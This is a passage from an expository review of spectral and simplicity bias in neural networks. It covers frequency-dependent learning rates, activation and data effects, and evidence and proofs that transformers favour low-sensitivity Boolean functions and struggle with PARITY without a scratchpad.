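When there are many evenly spread inputs, the patterns are waves, and λ falls as their frequency rises. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), two groups proved this in 2019 for wide two-layer networks with evenly distributed inputs, and later work extended the proofs to uneven ones. λ can fall steeply. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives exact rates for a simple network with a one-dimensional input and finds that after n steps, training has fitted frequencies up to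 roughly a constant times the fourth root of n. Doubling the highest frequency fitted therefore takes about 16 times as many steps.

### Where the explanation fails

Step 4 requires K to stay constant, which is exactly true only in the limit of infinite width with suitably scaled weights. In a very wide network, each weight moves so little that the output's response to the weights hardly changes. At ordinary widths, the response does change, and so does K, which researchers call feature learning. The patterns and their rates then shift during training, and the errors no longer follow fixed exponential curves. Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) also note in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* that the proof that K stays constant covers networks with a fixed number of outputs, and may not hold where that number grows with the width, as in large language models.

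The slow-to-fast order also appears in settings that this explanation does not cover. Rahaman and colleagues observed it in networks 256 units wide, trained with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight and so departs from step 2. Xu and colleagues report in their 2025 review that it also appears with quasi-Newton methods, which choose their steps by a different rule. If several training rules produce the same order, part of the cause must lie in the networks themselves.

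A second experiment by Rahaman and colleagues supports this. They trained a network on a sum of equally strong waves, then moved all its weights a fixed distance in a random direction and measured which waves remained in its output. Averaged over 100 directions, the high-frequency waves were much more fragile than the low-frequency ones. Rahaman and colleagues conclude that a network can express high frequencies only when its weights are finely tuned to work together, so the settings that do so fill a small volume of the space of weights. This claim is about the parameter-function map, so it would hold for any training method. The Oxford group makes the same kind of claim, but measures simplicity by description length instead of frequency.

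### Measurements in image classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from small networks or simple targets. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) measured frequency in modern image classifiers in two ways.

The first extends the noise experiment to CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues took some probability away from the correct label and spread it evenly over all the classes. The amount varied as a sine wave of the image's overall magnitude. They checked whether the network's predictions on new images matched the altered labels better than the original ones, which would mean it had learned the wave. Networks learned low-frequency waves almost at once but did not learn the highest-frequency ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned a wave of a given frequency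 more readily.

The second method needs no change to the training data. It blends one test image into another in about 50 to 100 stages and measures how much of the resulting change in the network's output occurs at high frequencies. As training went on, the output varied faster between images of different classes but more slowly between images of the same class.

Networks with higher test accuracy had a larger gap between the two. The gap also grew with more training images, better data augmentation (adding altered copies of the images), and self-distillation (training a network on the outputs of another with the same design). Better training thus gave functions with higher frequencies overall but lower frequencies near the examples of each class.

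This counts against the idea that a lower-frequency function is always better. An accurate classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a dog, and a sharp change requires high frequencies. The fall within classes also doesn't fit the idea that training adds faster variation everywhere. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs with 1,000 classes, frequencies between classes again rose during training, but within classes they fell in some networks and rose slowly in others. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues suggest that this is because ImageNet's classes are more varied internally. Consistent with this, the function computed by ResNet50, a standard image network, varied faster within the more varied classes. These measurements give only a partial picture of the function, because they follow straight lines between pairs of images, and most of the blends along those lines don't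 look like real photographs.

### The frequency of a function and the frequency of an image

Frequency has two easily confused meanings in work on images. The frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next. A plain grey square has only the lowest frequency, and a sharp edge contains high ones. The frequency of the function a network computes describes how quickly the network's output changes as the pixel values change. Spectral bias concerns the frequency of the function. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction in the 2019 paper.

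A function can respond to high image frequencies while varying slowly, or to low ones while varying rapidly. For example, a function might measure how strongly an image resembles a fine checkerboard by adding the pixel values on the white squares and subtracting those on the black ones. It responds to the highest image frequency, but its output rises steadily as the checkerboard gets stronger, so the function varies slowly. Another function might use only an image's average brightness, which is the lowest image frequency, and switch its answer each time the brightness rises by 1%. That function varies rapidly. Spectral bias therefore doesn't imply that networks ignore fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) studies a different tendency, which is to rely on coarse image features as a shortcut in tasks that depend on texture.

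The two kinds of frequency can still interact. When Fridovich-Keil and colleagues added label noise that varied along a single image pattern, networks learned the noise most easily if the pattern was coarse. Their possible explanations include the design of convolutional networks and the training data, which cover coarse patterns better because natural photographs differ from each other mostly in those patterns.

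### Dependence on the activation function

Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, removed spectral bias by replacing the ReLU with a function they call the Hat, which rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, and is 0 everywhere else. Since changing the network's units removed the bias, it does not come from gradient descent alone.

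The theory covers a network with one intermediate layer of n units and a one-dimensional input, in which training adjusts only the output weights. With ReLU units, the ratio of the largest λ to the smallest grows as n⁴, so doubling the width makes it about 16 times larger. With Hat units of a suitable width, the ratio stays bounded however many units there are. The ratios differ because a ReLU unit affects the output at every input above its threshold, whereas a Hat unit affects it only over a short range of inputs. Neighbouring ReLU units therefore do almost the same thing, and the output can vary rapidly only if their weights are precisely balanced. A Hat unit can correct the error in its own range with little effect elsewhere.

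Hong and colleagues then repeated the ten-wave experiment with six-layer networks. The Hat network fitted all ten frequencies quickly, and its loss was about 10⁻²² after 800 passes through the data. The ReLU network's loss was still about 10⁻³ after 80,000 passes. The Hat network also started with larger weights and used different step sizes, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function. The theorem does isolate that effect, but for a much simpler network.

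The size of the weights matters in its own right. The 2025 review gives a formula for a single tanh unit, whose output is an S-shaped function of its input multiplied by a weight w. The strength of frequency k in that output is proportional to

1 / sinh(πk / (2|w|)),

where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2 and grows exponentially when x is large. For w = 0.5, frequency 1 is about 290,000 times as strong as frequency 5. For w = 10, it is only 5.5 times as strong. A network with small weights therefore responds to training mainly at low frequencies, which helps explain why Xu, Zhang and Xiao could no longer see a clear order when they started from large weights. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends this kind of argument to deeper networks, where the smoothness of the network's function again determines how quickly the high-frequency part of the loss falls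 away.

The strength of ReLU's spectral bias lies between that of the Hat function and that of smoother functions. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) argues that ReLU units weaken the bias because each one can add a sharp bend to the function. But the activation function is not the only cause. *FreIE* (2025) found spectral bias in both linear and nonlinear models that forecast time series, and changing the activation function did little to reduce it in those models.

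### Dependence on the data

How easily a network fits a wave also depends on how the inputs are arranged. Rahaman and colleagues placed training inputs along a closed curve in the plane and trained networks to fit waves that ran along the curve. The bias towards slow waves was weaker on flower-shaped curves than on a circle, and it weakened further as they added petals. The petals make the curve move quickly back and forth across the plane, so a function that varies slowly across the plane can vary quickly along the curve.

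Hacohen and Weinshall (2022) proved, in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, that a deep linear network (one whose units have no activation function) with wide layers learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, whatever the labels are. These directions are the leading principal components of the data. The errors in the network's weights shrink exponentially, as in the kernel explanation, but here λ is the amount of variation in the inputs along each direction. Rescaling the data so that the inputs vary equally in every direction (whitening) removed the bias in their experiments with linear networks.

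The effect was strongest early in training in ordinary image networks. Separately trained networks tend to learn the same images first. Whitening the images cut this agreement by about half among the fifth of images that the networks learned fastest, but by much less over the whole dataset.

Combette and colleagues generalise the idea to nonlinear networks. Their result is the most direct challenge to the claim that training favours low frequencies as such. They study fully connected networks in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with initial weights chosen so that differences between inputs neither vanish nor grow without limit from layer to layer. In this limit, K(xᵢ, xⱼ) becomes proportional to how similarly the untrained network responds to the two inputs. If the inputs are not too large, this is close to the similarity of the inputs themselves. The network therefore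 learns patterns fastest when they match the main directions of the data.

Whether these patterns have low frequencies depends on how the inputs are represented. Suppose each input is a single number x, which the network receives as a long list of values sin(wx + b). The frequencies w come from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the shifts b are random. Combette and colleagues show that the rate for a wave of frequency ω is then proportional to

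e^(−(ω − μ)² / 2σ²) + e^(−(ω + μ)² / 2σ²).

With μ = 0 and σ = 5, the rate for a constant function (ω = 0) is about 3,000 times the rate for frequency 20, which is the usual spectral bias. With μ = 20, the order reverses, and the rate for frequency 20 is about 1,500 times the rate for the constant. The two cases differ only in the encoding of x, and they share the same target function, network and training rule.

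The theory assumes that K stays constant, and it covers activation functions such as tanh and sine but not ReLU, so it doesn't show how often practical networks depart from the usual order. It does show that gradient descent doesn't inherently favour low frequencies. In the kernel explanation, gradient descent favours patterns with large λ, and which patterns those are depends on the network and on how its inputs are represented.

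## Transformers and low sensitivity: the measurements

Most of the networks in the previous sections take an input of fixed size all at once. Text comes as a sequence, and the two main designs for sequences differ in which functions they favour. A recurrent network, such as the widely used LSTM (long short-term memory), reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory of fixed size at each step. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, receives all the symbols together. In each layer, a step called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions.

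PARITY is easy for an LSTM, which only needs to remember one bit and switch it at every 1. Transformers struggle with PARITY on long strings, yet they have replaced LSTMs in most language tasks. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) asked whether sensitivity could explain this. They divided average sensitivity by the length of the string, which gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the output. On this scale, PARITY scores 1 and a random function scores about 1/2.

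### Transformers and LSTMs with random weights

Bhattamishra and colleagues first tested untrained networks. They drew between 75 and 1,000 random networks for each combination of depth and width, mostly with 20-bit inputs, and estimated each network's sensitivity from 10,000 strings. When they drew every weight uniformly between −10 and 10, most transformers had a sensitivity close to zero. LSTMs were much more sensitive, though still less so than a random function, which has a sensitivity of 1/2. Adding layers raised sensitivity, but even 12-layer transformers stayed far below one-layer LSTMs. Transformers became less sensitive as the strings got longer, while LSTMs remained highly sensitive up to 200 bits.

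In practice, training does not start from weights that large. Under Xavier initialization, a common scheme that uses smaller weights in wider layers, both designs had low sensitivity, and transformers were only somewhat less sensitive. The large gap therefore depends on an unrealistic distribution of weights. Some of the low values may also come from networks that give nearly every string the same answer, an effect that Mingard and colleagues found in simpler networks. On seven-bit inputs, sensitivity correlated with entropy, and the comparison did not hold the number of 1s in the outputs fixed.

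A search for PARITY itself showed a clearer contrast between LSTMs and transformers. Among 10 million small LSTMs with five-bit inputs, about one in 30,000 computed PARITY, while none of 10 million random transformers did. PARITY is therefore much rarer among transformers than among LSTMs. If all 2^32 functions were equally likely, the rate would be one in 4.3 billion, and 10 million samples are too few to show whether the rate among transformers is lower than that. More recently, Kövér and colleagues measured the whole sensitivity profile of random transformers and found that it was heavily skewed towards zero and remained so after training.

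### After fitting random labels

Bhattamishra and colleagues next trained transformers and LSTMs, both with Xavier initialization, on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with labels chosen by coin toss. They used 20 such datasets and 100 runs of each architecture, and trained until the networks made no errors on the training strings. Sensitivity rose during training in both architectures, but the transformers consistently ended at lower values than the LSTMs.

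This is better evidence than the results from random networks, because the starting weights are realistic and the data hardly constrain the result. Among 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, almost certainly no two differ in only one bit. Functions of nearly any sensitivity can therefore fit the labels, so the difference must come from the networks and the way they train.

### Functions that depend on a few bits

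A sparse function depends on only k of its n input bits, so its average sensitivity is at most k. One such function is sparse parity, the parity of k chosen bits, where the network has to discover which bits those are. Transformers learned sparse parity almost perfectly from 30,000 training examples of 40 bits, four of them relevant. LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the training set but stayed near chance (50%) on new strings. The result reversed on full PARITY with 40 bits, where transformers had trouble fitting even the training examples.

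One experiment combined the two tasks in a single dataset of 30-bit inputs, where the first bit determined whether the label was the parity of all the bits or of only four. LSTMs learned the full parity and memorised the labels of the sparse-parity examples. Transformers learned the sparse parity and did no better than chance on the full-parity examples, so their training accuracy was about 75%.

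Transformers also reached perfect accuracy on clean test data when Bhattamishra and colleagues flipped between 5% and 20% of the sparse-parity training labels. Their training accuracy levelled off at the share of correct labels, so they had not memorised the wrong ones, though some did after much longer training. Transformers again generalised perfectly on ten random functions that each depended on five of 50 input bits, with 10% of labels wrong. LSTMs fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and scored below 75% on new strings.

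A preference for low average sensitivity cannot by itself explain this success. A function that returns 0 everywhere except on the roughly 15,000 training strings labelled 1 would fit the clean sparse-parity data perfectly. Its average sensitivity is about one millionth, compared with 4 for the sparse parity, so a learner that only minimised average sensitivity would choose something like this lookup table. Bhattamishra and colleagues also say that the bias does not directly explain the result, and that they don't know why LSTMs overfit.

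The advantage also has limits. With only 1,000 examples of sparse parity, transformers overfitted in every run. They also did not generalise well when five of 100 bits were relevant. When filler symbols between the bits made the inputs vary in length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally.

### Images and text

Pixels and words are not single bits that can be flipped, so in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity by adding small amounts of Gaussian noise. They divided each input into tokens, which are square patches of an image or pieces of words. They added noise to one token, checked whether the network's predicted class changed, and repeated this for every token. Sensitivity is the proportion of checks in which the prediction changed, averaged over the training set.

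| Data | Transformers | Other designs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.001 and 0.005 | 0.083 (ResNet-18), 0.083 (ConvMixer), 0.367 (DenseNet-121) |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing images | 0.010 | 0.045 (convolutional), 0.051 and 0.056 (fully connected) |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.019 | 0.034 (ConvNext) |
| MRPC sentence pairs | 0.002 | 0.15 (LSTM) |
| QQP question pairs | 0.03 | 0.09 (LSTM) |

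The strength of the noise differs between datasets, so only values in the same row are comparable. The networks in each image row had similar accuracy. ConvMixer processes images in patches, as the transformers do, but has no attention. Its sensitivity was as high as that of ResNet-18, an ordinary convolutional network, so patches alone don't explain the transformers' low sensitivity.

The size of the gap depends on the measure. On CIFAR-10, when the smaller kind of noise was spread over the whole image, ResNet-18's prediction changed about twice as often as the transformer's. When noise was added to one patch at a time, it changed about 17 times as often. Vasudeva and colleagues take this as a reason to use patches, since they separate the designs more clearly. The largest ratios therefore come from a measure chosen because it shows a larger difference.

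The evidence for text conflicts. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured sensitivity on two sets of film reviews, both by replacing words at random and by adding noise to the lists of numbers that represent words. They found transformers no less sensitive than LSTMs. Vasudeva and colleagues found transformers less sensitive, but they used different datasets and rescaled the lists to a standard size before adding noise. Without rescaling, a network that represents words by larger numbers can look less sensitive because the same noise is relatively smaller. The difference in rescaling could explain some of the disagreement, but not the results from replacing words.

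Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether low sensitivity is just a preference for using few tokens. They gave a one-layer attention model artificial sequences with two reliable clues to the label. One was a single type of token that appeared only with that label, and the other was which of two large groups of tokens was more common. The model relied on whichever clue gave the less sensitive rule. This was the special token when it appeared three times and the group majority was narrow. When the special token appeared once and the majority was wide, it was the majority, although relying on it meant using many more tokens.

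### Robustness to damaged images

Low sensitivity could make a network more reliable on imperfect inputs. Vasudeva and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on copies of its test images damaged in 14 ways, including blur, noise, snow and fog. Transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks on almost every kind of damage. Their advantage on several kinds of weather and digital damage is more informative than their results on noise, which are unsurprising because sensitivity is itself measured using noise.

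To separate the effect of sensitivity from that of the transformer's design, the researchers trained the same transformer in two further ways. One added noisy copies of the training images, and the other penalised changes in the output when a random patch received noise. Both methods lowered sensitivity and improved accuracy on damaged images, especially those with noise or blur. This supports a causal link between low sensitivity and robustness to damage that resembles the noise used in training, but it is weaker evidence for other kinds of damage.

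The penalty also made the network less fragile to changes in its weights. Adding random noise to the weights changed the output by 9.0 on average, compared with 39.2 after ordinary training. Hahn and Rofin base their explanation of the bias on a link between sensitivity and this fragility.

### When the training inputs are noisy

Low average sensitivity protects a function of bits against noise at test time. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the prediction changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. Noise in the training inputs, however, can change which function fits the data best. Peters, Deng and colleagues studied this case in *Trapped by simplicity* (2026). They computed each label from a clean string, flipped some of the string's bits, trained on the noisy strings and tested on clean ones.

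Transformers initially outperformed LSTMs. On the majority of five bits out of 20 or 40, with 2,000 examples and modest noise, the median of 300 transformers beat the best of 300 LSTMs. Transformers also learned the parity of four bits out of 20 more often than LSTMs did. But parity, and majority over an odd number of bits, are special cases, because the best guess at the label from a noisy string is the function's value on that string.

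For most functions, the best guess from a noisy string is not the original function. The guess also depends on the string's neighbours, so when their answers differ from the string's own, theirs can be the better guess. For a random truth table on many bits, Peters and colleagues show that the best guess has lower average sensitivity than the original function. If one bit in five flips, their formula gives about 0.34n instead of 0.5n, where n is the number of bits. They then trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that each depended on five to seven of ten bits. Accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible, but the networks often failed on clean strings, and they did worse the more the noise had lowered the sensitivity of the best guess.

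This failure could be due entirely to the data, since any learner that minimises error on noisy strings would move towards the wrong function. So Peters and colleagues looked for a case where the wrong function was barely more accurate. Their "trap" function returns 1 when exactly three or four of eight relevant bits are 1. With one bit in five flipped, the most accurate rule returns 1 when two, three or four of those bits are 1. This rule is right on about 62.4% of noisy examples, compared with 62.0% for the true function. Its average sensitivity is 2.6, while the true function's is 3.5. Transformers moved towards the less sensitive function. LSTMs also failed to learn the true one, because they memorised the training data.

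Transformers learned the true function when the training objective also rewarded higher sensitivity, which is good evidence that their bias towards low sensitivity had contributed to their earlier failure to learn it. The reward worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Even with it, transformers did not learn the majority function of four bits out of 30 at a higher noise level, where the wrong function was much more accurate on the noisy data.

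### Noisy parity and misleading clues

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) built on this work by comparing small transformers with fully connected networks. Each dataset contained one or more parity functions of about half the bits in a block. Paren varied a function's difficulty by changing the length of its block, and its usefulness by changing how often it agreed with the label. When there was a single function and some labels were wrong, transformers were less affected by the wrong labels than fully connected networks were, but more affected by longer blocks.

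A second kind of dataset contained five weak clues to the label and one strong one. Each weak clue was the parity of a block of two, four or six bits, and agreed with the label 60% of the time. The strong clue always agreed with the label, but its block could have up to 14 bits. With 8,000 training examples, both the transformers and the fully connected networks fitted the training data, but they generally failed to use the strong clue once its block reached ten bits. With unlimited new examples, the fully connected networks improved, while the transformers often did worse.

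Paren attributes the transformers' failure to their extreme simplicity bias. Slow training is another possible cause. Even with a single parity function and no misleading clues, transformers given fresh examples for 10,000 steps failed on blocks of more than ten bits. With 8,000 examples repeated many times, they could learn a 16-bit block in the same number of steps. At 18 bits, raising the number of examples from 8,000 to 80,000 cut test accuracy from 76% to 50% and left training accuracy at 51%. Increasing the number of steps in proportion to the data raised both to 100%.

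Longer blocks also make the task harder in two ways at once. Between ten-bit and 16-bit blocks, the number of relevant bits and the average sensitivity both rise from five to eight, and the number of ways to choose the relevant bits rises about 50-fold, from 252 to 12,870. Paren's transformers had about 35 times as many weights as the fully connected networks with the same width setting, and used different learning rates and safeguards against overfitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

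### What remains unknown about large language models

Most of these networks are tiny by current standards. In the sparse-parity experiments of Peters and colleagues, the median transformer had about 32,500 weights. For their comparisons on text, Vasudeva and colleagues trained each transformer and LSTM from scratch on one two-way classification task, whereas a large language model first learns to predict words across a vast body of text. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured one pretrained model, RoBERTa, on film reviews. It had lower sensitivity and higher accuracy than transformers and LSTMs trained from scratch, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from pretraining.

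The measures fit language models poorly because they count changes in a single label, while a language model writes a sequence and can work through intermediate steps before answering. Most of the Boolean experiments also use uniformly random bit strings, which are very unlike natural text. So these results don't establish how sensitive a large model's answers are, or whether sensitivity predicts which problems are hard for it.

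It is also unclear whether the bias is useful at that scale. Hahn and Rofin caution that low sensitivity need not help on real tasks. Peters and colleagues suspect that errors in training text make it harder for language models to learn exact skills such as arithmetic, where one changed digit can change the answer. But in their experiments with random functions, the best guess usually differed from the true function only when more than about 10% of the bits had flipped. Natural text may not contain that much noise.

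## Why sensitive functions are hard for transformers: the proofs

A transformer can compute PARITY on strings of any length, but training rarely finds weights that do so. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) set the weights of a two-layer transformer by hand and confirmed that it was correct on strings of up to 1,000 bits. The transformers they trained on PARITY did not learn it. Because suitable weights exist, the difficulty must come from where they lie among all possible weight settings, or from how training searches for them.

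### Ways to compute PARITY

The hand-built network counts the 1s. In the first layer, attention averages over the whole string, which gives the share of 1s. The network compares this share with each position's number divided by the string's length, and marks the position where the two match. That position's number equals the number of 1s. In the second layer, one attention head (a separate averaging unit) gives more weight to even positions and another to odd ones. The answer depends on which head picks up more of the mark. If a string has three 1s, the mark is at position 3, so the odd head picks up more of it and the network answers "odd".

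The network gives the correct answer a probability only barely above one half. With one natural setting of the weights and a string of about 1,000 bits, that probability is about 0.5000004.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, proved that a one-layer transformer cannot compute PARITY. Each attention head outputs a ratio of two weighted sums of the bits, so the final answer depends only on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of limited degree. A known theorem limits how often flipping a bit changes such a sign, so the network's average sensitivity can grow only about as fast as √n, where n is the number of bits. This is enough for MAJORITY, which one layer can compute, but PARITY has an average sensitivity of n.

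PARITY doesn't need a complicated program either. Hahn and Rofin show that two nested majority votes are enough. For each 1 in the string, the program checks whether more than half of all the 1s have appeared by that point. The number of 1s is odd exactly when most of them pass this check. In 111, the second and third pass, which is a majority, so the number is odd. In 1111, the third and fourth pass, which is only half, so the number is even. Transformers easily learn majority votes and comparisons of position, but they struggle with this combination of the two. Each vote contributes an average sensitivity of about √n, and nesting the votes multiplies these to about n.

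### How attention dilutes a single bit

An attention head computes a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. If the head spreads its attention evenly over n positions, each bit has weight 1/n, so flipping one bit hardly changes the average. Hahn proved in 2020 that without layer normalization (described below), flipping a bit changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n.

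This explains the trouble with PARITY, but it also suggests that FIRST should be hard, and transformers learn FIRST well. A head can concentrate on one position instead of spreading its attention evenly. In the network that Chiang and Cholak built for FIRST, the first bit receives a share of

e^c / (e^c + n − 1),

where c is the head's score for that position and all other positions score 0. With c = 5, the share is 60% for n = 100 but only 1.5% for n = 10,000. If c grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the share no longer vanishes. With c = ln n, it stays at about one half.

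Hahn and Rofin replaced the limit on each bit's influence with a limit on the combined influence of all the bits. They proved that for nearly every string of n bits, the changes in first-layer attention from flipping each bit on its own add up to at most a constant times log n, however strongly the heads concentrate their attention.

The reason is that the positions share a fixed total of attention. We can rank them by how much attention they attract, apart from the effect of the bits they hold. In almost every random string, at least a quarter of the positions ranked above the q-th hold the bit value that attracts more attention. Each of these receives at least as much attention as the q-th position, so the q-th can receive no more than about 4/q of the total, except for a few positions at the top of the ranking. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n is about ln n, the limits for all n positions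 add up to only a few times ln n.

This limit does not rule out FIRST, where only one bit affects the answer. In PARITY, flipping any of the n bits changes the answer, so something after the first averaging step must amplify each bit's influence.

### Layer normalization as an amplifier

In Hahn and Rofin's setting, that amplifier is layer normalization, a standard step that rescales the list of numbers at each position. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

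LN(y) = (y − mean) / √(variance + ε).

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. When the numbers are nearly equal, the divisor is tiny, so layer normalization magnifies their differences. With ε = 0, it turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), magnifying the differences a thousandfold. Chiang and Cholak used this effect to make their PARITY network's answers as confident as they liked at every input length.

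Hahn and Rofin measured the total amplification by taking the largest factor at any position in each layer, adding 1, and multiplying the results across layers. They proved that

C × (mean squared amplification) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of attention heads per layer and C depends on the size of the weights and of the position codes (the numbers that tell the network where each bit is). C doesn't depend on n or on how strongly the first layer concentrates its attention.

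For PARITY, the main term on the right is 4.7 at 100 bits and 33 at 10,000 bits, and it keeps growing with input length. If the weights stay the same size, the amplification must eventually grow too. For MAJORITY, the main term falls from about 0.37 to 0.26 over the same range, and for FIRST it is close to zero, so neither requires growing amplification on average.

MAJORITY does need amplification on some strings. Its sensitivity reaches about n/2 on strings with nearly equal numbers of 0s and 1s. A version of the inequality that applies to individual strings therefore requires amplification that grows roughly as the fourth root of n, either on those strings or on their neighbours.

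### Why strong amplification is fragile

Layer normalization magnifies differences by a factor of 1,000 only when its inputs are nearly equal, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Small random changes to the weights are likely to spread the inputs further apart. Hahn and Rofin turned this observation into a theorem about sharpness, in four steps.

1. Shift all the weights by a small random amount. Just before each layer normalization, the network adds a list of d adjustable numbers, called biases, where d is the network's width. The random shift in these biases moves the input to the normalization in a random direction in d dimensions.
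2. Amplification by a factor F requires that input to land in a region of radius proportional to 1/F. The probability of this is roughly proportional to (1/F)^(d−1). For a width of 128, doubling F makes it 2^127 times smaller.
3. After the shift, strong amplification has therefore almost certainly disappeared. By the inequality above, the network's average sensitivity must now be small compared with n.
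4. A function with high average sensitivity has much of its Fourier-Walsh weight at high degree, and one with low average sensitivity does not. The shifted network must therefore give different outputs from the original on many inputs.

Sharpness here means the average squared change in the output when the weights move a distance ρ in a random direction, averaged over all inputs. The position codes stay fixed. For long inputs and small ρ, the theorem gives

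sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / (2n) − L × e^(−Ω(d)),

where L is the number of layers and the last factor shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The output must lie between −1 and 1 on every input, and the width must be more than 12 times the number of layers. This second condition is needed because each layer can still amplify a little after the shift, and the effects multiply across layers. Typical language models meet it easily. LLaMA 7B, for example, has a width of 4,096 and 32 layers.

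If the outputs are exactly −1 and 1, the 2 in the formula disappears, and the bound for PARITY is 1 for a wide network. Sharpness would be 1 if the shifted network returned 0, halfway between the two answers, on every input. For FIRST and MAJORITY, average sensitivity divided by n goes to zero as n grows, so the theorem sets no minimum sharpness.

The theorem fixes the size of the shift first and then lets the inputs grow. At any one length, a small enough shift may do no harm, but for every shift there is a length beyond which a typical PARITY network fails. This affects generalization from short strings to long ones, because even if some weight setting computes PARITY at every length, training that ends very close to that setting but not exactly at it will produce a network that fails on long enough strings.

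The theorem also depends on the size of the position codes. Kozachinskiy and colleagues constructed a four-layer transformer that computes PARITY without layer normalization. Its position codes grow roughly as the tenth power of the position, so the correct position's attention score exceeds all others by a margin that grows at least as fast as n^6, and nearly all the attention goes there. This is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's result, because their constant C increases with the position codes. But it shows that the weights and position codes must be limited in size for layer normalization to be the only possible amplifier. The common position codes based on sine waves are limited in this way.

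### Sharpness in trained networks

Hahn and Rofin trained two-layer transformers of width 128 on PARITY, MAJORITY, FIRST and MEAN, which returns the average of the bits. They used every string length from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each function and length. They measured sharpness by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the weights.

For PARITY, sharpness rose by about 0.05 with each extra bit and was already near the theoretical value of 1 at about 30 bits. For MAJORITY it rose by about 0.002 per bit, for FIRST by less than 0.0001, and for MEAN it did not rise. The figures exclude runs that failed to fit the function, so they describe the solutions training found, not how often it found them.

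Transformers did learn PARITY at these lengths. In 39 successful runs at 25 bits, sharpness jumped just as the error fell to zero. It later declined, but even after 100,000 steps it remained well above the level for the less sensitive functions. So training can reach a sharp solution, at least on short strings.

The networks also showed the predicted trade-off between large weights and strong amplification. Weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training, made the weights smaller and the amplification larger. On five-bit strings, PARITY looked like the other functions. On longer strings, networks that computed it needed larger weights for the same amplification, or more amplification for the same weights.

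Hahn and Rofin also tested how transformers generalise to unseen inputs. They generated ten random functions on 10 bits and, for each function, trained transformers on ten training sets of each of three sizes: 128, 256 and 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. They then recorded each network's answers on all 1,024 inputs. The resulting function had lower average sensitivity than the original, and the difference was larger with fewer training examples.

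To compare sharpness fairly, the researchers trained new transformers on the full truth table of each original function and of each function that a network had produced from partial data. The transformers trained on the produced functions were less sharp than those trained on the originals. This is expected if training prefers flat solutions and flat solutions have low sensitivity. The theorem covers only the link between sharpness and sensitivity; the claim that training prefers flat solutions comes from other research on gradient descent.

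### Why a scratchpad helps

Transformers solve PARITY well when they can use a scratchpad, meaning they write down intermediate results before answering. For the string 1011, the scratchpad lists the parity after each bit: 1, 1, 0, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next bit, and is 0 if the two are equal and 1 otherwise.

The average sensitivity of each step is therefore 2 instead of n, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin proved a general version for finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read one symbol at a time. Each step depends only on the bits that encode the current state and the next symbol, so its sensitivity has a fixed limit. The sharpness theorem then no longer sets a minimum sharpness for long inputs.

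They tested this by training a small transformer of width 32 to write out the running parities in a scratchpad. Sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits and increased little with length. They could not feasibly train networks to compute PARITY at such lengths without a scratchpad.

Low sensitivity removes an obstacle to learning but doesn't prove that learning will succeed. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) bounds the error on new inputs for functions with few Fourier-Walsh terms and low degree. It constructs flat solutions for these functions, then applies a PAC-Bayes theorem. For PARITY, the bound grows linearly with string length when the network writes intermediate steps and exponentially when it does not. Both are upper bounds, so the comparison is between guarantees rather than actual errors.

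The guarantee assumes an idealized learner whose solution is no sharper than the constructed one and has no larger weights. In small experiments with functions of degree 1 to 5, trained networks met this condition by a factor of about 100. But the fully proved bound is very loose. For functions made of ten two-bit parities on 20 bits, Lintilhac and Shaikh's bound becomes informative only at about two billion examples, although there are only about a million different inputs. If one term in the bound is measured instead of proved, 8,192 examples are enough.

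### Other reasons why parities are hard to learn

Sensitivity may not be the only obstacle. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, studied a harder task, in which the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits. They extended an earlier proof that gradient-based training can't learn this task efficiently if the subset's size is proportional to the input's length and the gradients contain tiny worst-case errors. The proof covers any model whose output changes smoothly enough with its weights, not just transformers.

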